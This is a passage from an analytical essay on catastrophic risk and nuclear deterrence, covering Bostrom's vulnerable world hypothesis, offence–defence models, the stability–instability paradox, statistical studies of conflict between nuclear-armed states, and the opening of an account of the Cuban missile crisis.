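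### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that almost guarantee civilisation's devastation, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

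The *semi-anarchic default condition* is roughly how the world is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. There are also very many actors with the usual range of human motives. Most act in their own interests, but a few belong to what Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

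Bostrom's main example is a world of "easy nukes", in which a battery, a metal object and some glass are enough to make a nuclear bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and others would have made the discovery anyway. A government that closed every physics department would have made the expelled students wonder why. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have been willing to confiscate batteries and glass, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of individuals would each have destroyed a city, out of ideological hatred, delusion, a wish for revenge or simple curiosity. Punishment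 would not have prevented this even if the police had caught every culprit.

The easier a weapon is to use, the less destructive each use has to be to endanger civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year producing a pathogen that would kill billions in a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years in its present condition. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

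A world with only a few holders can also be vulnerable. In a scenario that Bostrom calls "safe first strike", only large states can build nuclear weapons, but navies can easily track missile submarines, an explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider radius, and missile launches are very hard to detect. Neither side then has a secure second strike, so whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed, or believes that it will. Two ordinary governments each have a strong reason to attack, and *p* may be large for both, whereas the danger from the million holders in the table comes from the tiny fraction who want destruction. This is the version of the peace-or-attack game in which a surprise attack destroys the victim's whole arsenal, and the danger again comes from the first-strike advantage.

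Pure error is another category. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 they expected the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because a lithium isotope they had assumed would contribute nothing supplied more than half the energy. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. Deterrence cannot prevent such a mistake, and a single holder of destructive power is enough to make it. Bostrom also describes a vulnerability in which many people each do slight damage, as with greenhouse gases, but no single agent in that case has great destructive power.

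Bostrom's hypothesis is weaker than the strong form of the claim. It concerns certain possible technologies, not destructive power in general. It also does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because civilisation might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, raised a similar worry, that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources, freely used, "is enough to easily destroy the world". Everyone would then have this power, and with eight billion people, keeping the yearly risk to 1% would require the average person's yearly chance of destroying the world to be about one in 800 billion.

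### Whether destruction is getting cheaper

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers. Many people in the technology industry believe they are, he noted, but he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. The claim has some plausibility, since an arsonist could always burn down a crowded theatre. Hanson also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality that rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, the Kalashnikov and the nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need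 large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

Sandberg's result bears directly on Christiano's worry, which depends on how much destruction one person's share can buy. If lethality per dollar stays flat, that amount grows only as fast as people get richer. But a thief does not pay for development, so a weapon that was expensive to build can still be cheap to use. A larger difficulty is that the hypothesis is about a sudden discovery, which earlier trends might not predict.

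Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking as an expert in explosives. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but someone who did not know nuclear physics could reasonably doubt that pushing two inert lumps of metal together could flatten a city. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin layer of oxide. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so if they learned enough chemistry to ignite the sand, the fire could consume everything in its path. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could live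 in a vulnerable world for a long time without suspecting it.

Billions of years without an accidental catastrophe are poor evidence that people would find it hard to cause one deliberately. Nielsen argues that chance events have produced very few of the possible arrangements of matter, and that people who understand what they are looking for can search much more efficiently.

All this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and Nielsen acknowledges that nobody can test it in the usual sense, because it covers every technology that might ever exist. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as it is. He thinks most people assume something like this without arguing for it. Hanson's complaint about missing data therefore weakens the claim that the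 world is already becoming more vulnerable, but barely affects the claim that it might become so. Hanson also notes that lawyers warn against making law from extreme cases, and he fears that policy based on very unlikely catastrophes could go wrong in the same way.

### How many people want a catastrophe

The yearly risk from malice depends on how many people are both able and willing to cause a catastrophe. Brewer (2022), in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that few people want one. Those who want it for its own sake, such as members of a world-ending cult, cannot be negotiated with, but because there are so few of them, she expects them to be less competent and worse connected than other dangerous groups. More people would threaten or cause a disaster for some further purpose, and she thinks there are ways of dealing with them short of surveillance.

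Her argument is strongest for weapons that need a team, because people who want to end the world would have to find each other and keep their plan secret. It is weak for a weapon that one person could make in an afternoon, because competence then hardly matters. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In today's population that would be over 8,000 people. He offers no survey or count to support this figure, and it is probably the least secure number in the argument.

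Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, meaning the number of people willing to attack, would reduce the risk from easily available weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology, and it could be one or several thousand. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between half the present residual and all of it, a range of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual prevents devastation in 5% to 10% of cases. For the same reason, an error of a factor of two in the one-in-a-million estimate makes little difference.

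Membership of the residual can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He relies on the novel and the scholarly literature on totalitarian ideology and gives no data on actual would-be mass killers, so the size of the effect is unknown. But if he is even partly right, politics can change the minimum level of risk.

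### Attack, defence and growing investment

Even a determined attacker may fail. The *offence–defence balance* is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, and some writers doubt that technology shifts it very much. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and the cost of sequencing a human genome by a factor of about a million, without a matching rise in damage from hackers or biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population fluctuated widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. On this view, defenders adapt, as when a president's guards put him behind armour and bulletproof glass after accurate rifles made it easier to shoot him from a distance.

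The war figures are a poor measure of the balance, though, because they also depend on how often governments choose to fight. The balance has also clearly undergone large shifts, such as when cannon that could knock down castle walls arrived. Adaptation takes time, which a defender does not have if the first attack destroys everything.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more while the ratio between them stays the same. One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker and a defender search separately for the same *N* flaws, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to end up with

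*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

If an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching for ten flaws and each finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Greater investment by both sides therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

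Their model of an invasion works in a similar way. The attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front, and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. While both armies are small, the defender has to spread its troops thinly, and the attacker can concentrate on a few points. Above a certain density, extra troops at a point don't help. Once both armies are large enough for the defender to hold every point at half that density, an attacking army of equal size can't break through. The pattern appears when the defender wins wherever both sides have committed as much as is useful, and eventually has enough to commit that much everywhere.

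Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, since interceptors packed densely enough would interfere with one another. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. If ten missiles face ten interceptors, one gets through on average. If a thousand face a thousand, a hundred get through. As with the warheads that survive a surprise attack, the number that get through grows even though the ratio of missiles to interceptors stays the same. That growth may strengthen deterrence between governments, but it only increases the damage from an attacker who does not care about retaliation.

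The reassuring half of the software model is weaker when there are many attackers. Suppose the defender has found five of the ten flaws, and twenty attackers search independently, each finding half of the ten. Together they will almost certainly find all five that remain. A defender against many attackers therefore has to close nearly every gap, and may have to close all of them if one successful attack is fatal. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism for future work, so their models do not settle the cases that worry Bostrom most.

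They also leave open whether an advantage for the attacker makes war more likely. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when the balance is intermediate, because keeping the peace then takes heavy armament and any wars are large. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. This last result would not hold for a weapon whose every use is a catastrophe.

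### Remedies and whether the instability is inherent

If some remedy makes the system last without putting a ruler over its members, then instability is not inherent in a system of agents with great destructive power. The strong form of the claim would be close to true if nothing short of a world government could make the system last.

Controlling materials has worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons. No group other than a state is believed to have ever possessed one. The barrier is the fissile material rather than the energy, since Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. States have kept fissile material in few hands through treaties and inspections, without a world government. Christiano's title, *Surveil things, not people*, suggests extending this approach to other dangerous technologies. Controlling materials would have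 been useless in the world of easy nukes, where the ingredients were in every home. The approach therefore depends on whether a weapon requires materials that are hard to get. People have some influence over this. Bostrom, for example, advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce.

Better defences could also end a period of vulnerability. In the survival formula, ten years at a 1% annual risk, followed by complete safety, leave the system with a little over a 90% chance of survival. Bostrom therefore favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but he does not think that this would be enough where defence is permanently harder than attack. Ćirković would go further and map the possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid developing those that would by default destroy civilisation.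 Such a map could itself be dangerous. Nielsen suggests that talking about some technologies can help bring them about, and thinks that early warnings about AI inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

Where controlling materials and building defences cannot be relied on, Bostrom sees two general remedies. One is preventive policing that can stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines every citizen wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, with software monitoring the recordings. States could do this at home without a higher authority, so it would deal with lone attackers and leave the system of states in place. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to take part, and some might refuse because they value privacy. Domestic surveillance also would not stop states from attacking each other, and Bostrom thinks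 it might even make wars between them worse.

His other remedy is global governance strong enough to enforce a ban on such attacks. This would end the system of agents in the sense used here, and it is essentially what Russell wanted in 1945. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, also considered global coordination unavoidable in the long run. He described solving the AI control problem as just "delaying the inevitable" in that respect, although he thought it well worth doing.

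Bostrom's own discussion contains a counterexample to the idea that stability requires a ruler who can enforce peace. He remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Those two countries have no such ruler above them, yet it is hard to imagine either launching a surprise attack, however safe it was. Bostrom considers it difficult to bring about this change of attitude between hostile powers, but easier than reforming every member of the apocalyptic residual. For a few states, then, the danger depends on their motives and on the first-strike advantage. The case for inherent instability is stronger for millions of individuals, because someone among them will always have the wrong motives.

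A world government would reduce the number of holders of destructive power, perhaps to one, but that one could still make a mistake, split in a civil war or fall into the hands of a tyrant. Bostrom grants that it would be a single point of failure, and that a bad regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If a constant yearly risk eventually dooms a system of states, it eventually dooms a world state too, so the existence of such a risk does not show that anarchy is worse. To show that, one would have to show that the yearly risk is higher, or harder to reduce, without a world government.

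Hanson objects that the literature on governance describes many harms as well as benefits, and that anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look equally hard for new reasons to want less. Nielsen hopes that people could design surveillance with very strong guarantees of liberty, though he has not worked out how. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually leads to totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalises more people, and the larger residual then seems to justify more surveillance. How serious this would be depends on how many plots surveillance stops and how many more plotters it creates. If it stopped nine plots in ten, the number of plotters would have to grow more than tenfold before there were more successful attacks than without surveillance.

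## The stability–instability paradox and the statistics on nuclear-armed states

Even among states, where deterrence has the best chance of working, nuclear weapons might prevent only the largest wars. According to the stability–instability paradox, two governments that are confident neither will use nuclear weapons may feel free to fight over smaller issues.

### Why safety from nuclear war might permit smaller wars

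The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart stated the stability–instability paradox clearly in 1956, but scholars usually credit the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who worked out its logic in a 1965 essay without naming it. Snyder's thesis, quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021), was that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance". Suppose two rivals can each retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a nuclear first strike. Starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for either, so neither can credibly threaten one over a disputed valley. The troops near the valley then decide who gets it, and the side with the stronger army has little reason to hold back.

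During the Cold War, this reasoning led American strategists to fear a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Many of them wanted to make the nuclear balance less stable, though they spoke instead of "coupling" a European war to a global nuclear one.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, discussed the paradox in 1984 but doubted its conclusion. He argued that an attacker could not be sure that "the situation would remain under control". A secure second strike removes the reason to start a nuclear war deliberately, but a local commander may still exceed his orders, or a raid on a radar station may look like the start of a larger attack. Schelling had made a similar point in 1966, when he wrote that a main consequence of limited war is to raise the risk of a larger one.

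Both camps accept that fear of escalation restrains limited war, but they disagree about how much of that fear remains once neither side has a reason to strike first.

### Models of deliberate and accidental escalation

Kroenig and Trager (2015) turned Snyder's argument into a game in the unpublished manuscript *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. Two states share something of value, and either can start a conventional war over it. Once the war begins, both decide simultaneously whether to launch a nuclear attack. If either would rather strike first than fight conventionally, the other expects a nuclear attack and wants to launch its own first. Both foresee this, so neither starts the conventional war.

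In an example with invented numbers, state A holds half of a prize worth 1 and would win a conventional war for all of it 70% of the time. The cost of that war to A is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so A gains from fighting only when the cost is below 0.2, which is 20% of the time. A nuclear first strike would win the prize with probability *b* and cost A an average of 5 × (1 − *b*). State B has no first strike worth attempting. If *b* is 90%, a first strike is worth 0.4 to A, less than any conventional war A would choose to start, so A starts a conventional war 20% of the time. If *b* is 93%, the chance of a conventional war falls to 12%. If *b* is 95%, a first strike is worth 0.7, which is better than any conventional war, so A never starts one.

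A larger first-strike advantage made peace harder to keep in the peace-or-attack game, but here it keeps the peace, because Kroenig and Trager assume that states can use nuclear weapons only after a conventional war has begun. A state that stays peaceful is therefore safe from a surprise nuclear attack, whereas Schelling's householder had no such guarantee. The model shows that Snyder's logic is consistent, but it leaves out the main danger of an unstable nuclear balance, which is a surprise attack in peacetime. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that other models do not produce the paradox. For example, if the states have private information, a nuclear advantage can make its owner more aggressive.

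Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, took up the possibility that worried Jervis, in which nobody chooses nuclear war but a conventional war may still turn into one. A defender first decides how heavily to arm, which sets its chance *w* of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to make a move for some disputed asset, and the defender either gives way or fights. While they fight, there is a constant risk *n* per month of an accidental nuclear exchange. The conventional fighting ends at a rate of α/[*w*(1 − *w*)] per month, where α is a constant, so one-sided wars end quickly and even ones drag on. The chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

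*n* / (*n* + α/[*w*(1 − *w*)]),

which is the monthly risk multiplied by the expected length of the war. With a risk of 0.1% a month and α set at 0.025, an evenly matched war lasts about ten months and has a 1% chance of going nuclear. If the defender's chance of winning is 90%, the war lasts under four months and the nuclear risk is 0.36%. At 99% it lasts twelve days and the risk is 0.04%.

The defender can deter a challenge only if it is willing to fight and the challenger is not. Let *v* be the value of the asset to a state, *c* its monthly loss from fighting, and *N* its loss from a nuclear exchange. Leaving aside the cost of arming, the defender is willing to fight if *w* is at least 1 − α*v*/(*c* + *nN*), where *v*, *c* and *N* are the defender's. The challenger is unwilling if *w* is at least α*v*/(*c* + *nN*), where they are the challenger's.

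Nuclear risk can therefore discourage both the challenger and the defender from fighting, and which effect matters depends on the stakes. Suppose α is still 0.025, and each side loses 1 a month while fighting and would lose 500 in a nuclear exchange. If both value the asset at 32, the defender needs an 80% chance of winning to deter a challenge when there is no nuclear risk, but only 53% when the risk is 0.1% a month. If both value it at 16, the same risk raises the requirement from 60% to 73%. The defender would fight anyway when the stakes are high, so the nuclear risk mainly deters the challenger. When the stakes are low, the challenger's best hope is that the defender will not think the asset worth a nuclear risk. Schram uses this to explain why the United States could rely on nuclear risk to protect West Germany but avoided it in Vietnam.

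A higher nuclear risk also narrows the range of cases in which both sides would choose to fight, so conventional wars become rarer. This supports the paradox, though some wars are avoided because the defender gives way. In the high-stakes example, the range disappears once the risk passes about 0.12% a month. An accidental nuclear war is therefore possible only when fighting carries some nuclear risk, but not enough to prevent fighting altogether. The earlier models had a similar dangerous middle range of arsenals.

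Schram's model and Snyder's argument differ on how states fight. If long wars are more dangerous, a government that means to fight may use more force to finish quickly. Schram's example is Hungary in 1956, where 30,000 Soviet troops invaded and defeated the uprising in eight days, although Soviet leaders thought the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West. The case fits the model, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to want a quick victory, such as the fear that the revolt would spread. The model also assumes that the asset is never worth a deliberate nuclear strike and that only the defender can arm. Schram says future work should examine cases where a heavier opening attack carries more nuclear risk.

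In an earlier model by the political scientist Robert Powell, nuclear danger can itself encourage small wars. A weak but determined state makes a limited attack because its stronger opponent finds the risk of escalation too high to respond with full force. In Snyder's account, by contrast, the attacker feels safe because escalation is unlikely. A rise in minor clashes after two rivals acquire nuclear weapons would fit either account, so telling them apart requires comparing nuclear-armed pairs with more stable and less stable balances.

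### Whether stable pairs have more disputes

Kroenig and Trager attempted this comparison for 1950 to 1992. Their data have 624 entries, one for each pair of nuclear-armed states in each year. Each entry records whether the pair had a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a war. There were 46 such disputes.

They coded a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, either with missiles or bombers that could cover the distance between the capitals or with missiles on submarines. They coded 306 entries as stable. Disputes occurred in 10% of the stable entries (roughly 32) and 4% of the unstable ones (roughly 14).

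Kroenig and Trager then controlled for distance, conventional strength, democracy, trade and the time since the last dispute. Moving from instability to stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952%. For an otherwise average pair, the estimated probability rose from 0.05% a year to 0.5%. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals from almost zero to 0.4% for unstable pairs and from almost zero to 3.4% for stable ones. The association was statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

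A state can be able to reach an enemy without having a secure second strike. Under this coding, even Rovere's ten obsolete bombers would have counted towards a stable balance if they had had the range. Kroenig and Trager partly addressed this by trying two other measures. The first also counted a pair as unstable if either side held at least 75% of the pair's warheads. The second was an index from 0, for pairs in which a state had fewer than a hundred warheads or no reliable means of delivery, to 5, for pairs in which both had at least ten thousand warheads and three means of delivery. On all three measures, stability was associated with more disputes.

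The sample also contains fewer independent observations than its size suggests. Only nine countries had nuclear weapons at any time in those years, which makes at most 36 pairs, and the same pairs are counted again each year. Thirty years of peace between Britain and France, for example, count as thirty observations even though they are not independent of one another.

Causation may also run the other way, since states that expect to quarrel have more reason to build weapons that can reach each other. To check this, Kroenig and Trager predicted each pair's stability from the two states' general capabilities and added the prediction to the analysis. The estimated increase was still roughly 400%. The result also held when they dropped the American–Soviet and Indian–Pakistani pairs. But general capabilities do not show whom a government fears, and China's rivalries with both superpowers stayed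 in the data. The study gives some support to Snyder's version of the paradox, but the tenfold effect should not be taken literally.

### Whether nuclear-armed pairs fight fewer wars

Most other statistical studies have examined what happens when states have any nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared every pair of states in the world. When both had nuclear weapons, war was far less likely, but the two took more risks in minor disputes, as the paradox predicts. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

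*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were neither more nor less prone to minor conflict. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. After replicating the 2009 study, Bell and Miller (2013) explained that a computational error had exaggerated its estimate of the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

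A rough calculation shows how implausible the original figure was. If an ordinary pair of states went to war once in 5,000 years, a pair 2.7 million times less likely to do so would go to war once in 13.5 billion years, about the age of the universe. A few decades of data could not support such an estimate.

The studies also differ in how they treat the other reasons nuclear-armed states have for not fighting. Bell and Miller point out that most of these states are far apart, and that a conventional war between great powers would be terrible even without nuclear weapons. When they accounted for how much each pair had fought before both states had the bomb, the extra minor conflict disappeared, because some rivals were already in conflict before they acquired nuclear weapons and continued afterwards.

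The estimated effect of nuclear weapons on war depends heavily on which states are used for comparison. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 nuclear-armed pairs between 1954 and 2010, totalling 1,115 pair-years. If similar pairs without nuclear weapons fought once every 5,000 years, one would expect 0.2 wars over that period even if nuclear weapons made no difference, so a record of one war or none would not be evidence of restraint. If the comparison were with bitter rivals that fight once a century, one would expect eleven wars, and the same record would be strong evidence of restraint. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counts only two cases in which the forces of nuclear-armed states fought each other, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 and the Kargil war of 1999. India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025.

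"Not significantly less likely" is therefore a weak finding. It means that the effect cannot be distinguished statistically from zero, and with so few wars, a test was unlikely to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

Bailo and Goldsmith's figures also show that conflict is concentrated in a few pairs of states. On their scale from 0 to 6, nuclear-armed pairs averaged 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons 0.01. But 25 of the 44 nuclear-armed pairs had no conflict, and five pairs account for roughly 85% of the total. Comparing the averages therefore mostly means comparing a few rivalries with thousands of pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, that had no reason to fight.

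They therefore took three rivalries and built an artificial comparison for each from other pairs of states. They weighted these pairs so that their combined level of conflict matched the rivalry's as closely as possible before both rivals had nuclear weapons. If the two levels diverged afterwards, nuclear weapons might be the reason.

| Rivalry | Both nuclear-armed from | Main pairs in the comparison | Conflict afterwards |
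|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel, Greece–Turkey | Well above the comparison |
| China–India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica, Greece–Turkey | Close to the comparison |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia, Greece–Turkey | Below the comparison |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox, and an insurgency in Kashmir that began before 1990 could explain part of the rise in fighting between them. Egypt and Israel, which make up more than half of the comparison, had also been formally at peace since 1979. The North Korean result is based on only four years of data. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested the conditions they drew from Powell's model, in which the paradox appears when the weaker side cares more about the dispute. India and Pakistan met those conditions and fought more, but North Korea and the United States also met them and did not fight more.

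Findings on conflict between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states are no more settled. Bell and Miller found more minor conflict when only one side had nuclear weapons, apparently because new nuclear powers widen their interests and enter disputes with states they had not fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalysed this evidence using a different method of accounting for differences between pairs of states. It found that the emboldening effect was fragile, but that nuclear-armed states were consistently less likely to be the targets of disputes. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, looked at all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. In research on who wins nuclear crises, Higgins et al., in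 *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that conclusions about the value of a larger arsenal also depended heavily on how researchers coded the cases and which statistical model they chose.

The evidence that nuclear weapons discourage attacks on their owners is fairly consistent but modest. The evidence that they cause more small wars between nuclear-armed rivals depends mainly on one rivalry, between India and Pakistan, and one unpublished dataset.

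### Whether the long peace could be luck

Another approach is to treat the whole world as the system and ask whether large wars have become rarer since 1945. The great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale in that period, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the "long peace". But very large wars were always rare, so it is difficult to tell whether they have become rarer.

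The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that wars break out at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which a few events are far larger than the rest. Such a process produces long quiet stretches with an occasional catastrophe. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 fit this description well. On the curve he fitted to wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

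Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the change, he kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly reassigned their sizes at random. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The recent pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes a passage from his original paper that puts the figure at 100 to 140 years.

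The 62% figure is the chance of finding such a stretch anywhere in the simulated record. A proponent of nuclear deterrence could reply that the theory applies specifically to the years after 1945. If 24 large wars fall at random over 181 years, the chance that five or fewer fall in the last 64 is about 10%. That is more suggestive than 62%, but still compatible with chance. The choice of window also makes the recent period look more peaceful, because it begins just after the Second World War broke out and so excludes that war.

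The results are also consistent with a fall in the rate of large wars. One would have expected about ten after 1939 at the earlier rate and five at half that rate, and five occurred. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but thinks the change cannot have been dramatic.

A bigger problem with using this test to assess the claim about nuclear weapons is that it counts the wrong wars. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent wars between nuclear-armed states, and perhaps attacks on them. The large wars since 1945 include the Korean, Vietnam and Iran–Iraq wars, none of which was a declared war between two nuclear powers. Deterrence could have worked perfectly between the superpowers without preventing any of these. The data also end in 2003, long before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

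Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record, covering 565 conflicts over two thousand years. The average wait between conflicts that killed at least five million people was 93 years. If such conflicts occur at random, about half of sixty-year periods would contain none. When they scaled past deaths up to today's world population, the average wait fell to 35 years, and about 18% of sixty-year periods would still contain none. They concluded that the data gave no evidence for or against a structural change.

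Taleb goes further in his later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), and says that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing. The failure to detect a decrease does not establish this, because the record is too short to show whether wars have become rarer.

Researchers who look for a break in the historical record of war often find one, but the dates they propose vary. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence that the risk of dying in battle fell from 1947 onwards. It also lists breaks that others have proposed, including the 1830s, 1910, 1950, 1965 and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) starts from an estimate of 1950 and combines it with changes in how often certain words appear in books, on the strong assumption that both records changed at the same time. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports a long peace, but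 its method used a prior that favoured breaks in 1914 and 1939.

A break around 1950 would fit the arrival of nuclear weapons on both sides of the Cold War, but it would fit the founding of NATO, the exhaustion of Europe or the memory of two world wars equally well. A single time series for the whole world is not enough to separate these causes.

### Inferring the risk of a war that has never happened

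None of these records includes a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Clauset's model implies a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years, but only if future wars follow the same process as those since 1823. Cirillo and Taleb note that no conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the world's population, and that people now have the technology to kill everyone. Any estimate for wars that would kill more than 19% but not everyone has to extrapolate from less deadly wars. The record is also biased, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to compile it.

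Disputes are more common than wars, but they still provide limited evidence about the risk of nuclear war. If each of Kroenig and Trager's 46 disputes had a 3% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still have been a 25% chance that none of them did.

Under the stability–instability paradox, a stable nuclear balance could make each dispute less dangerous while making disputes more frequent. In Kroenig and Trager's raw figures, stable pairs had disputes about two and a half times as often as unstable ones. If stability caused that difference, it would have to cut the chance that a dispute turns nuclear by more than 60% to lower the overall risk of nuclear war from disputes. A secure second strike may well do that, but no dispute has turned nuclear, so the statistics cannot show whether it does.

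## Crises between nuclear-armed states

Where there is too little data for statistics, historians can still examine what leaders knew, what they ordered and whether anyone carried out the orders. Three crises have left enough evidence for this: Cuba in 1962, Kargil in 1999, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

### Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and American forces prepared to invade the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

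During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy was willing to trade concessions with Khrushchev even though the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. His willingness is easier to explain by the damage that even a few Soviet weapons could have done if they survived an American attack than by relative power. He also had to think about West Berlin, which Soviet troops could have seized.

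Both leaders were looking for a way out, but they did not control everything their forces did. Four Soviet submarines had set out for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American ships hunted them for days and set off small explosions to signal them to surface. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard one of them, B-59. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he recalled temperatures of 50°C, carbon dioxide at several times the permitted level, and sailors fainting.

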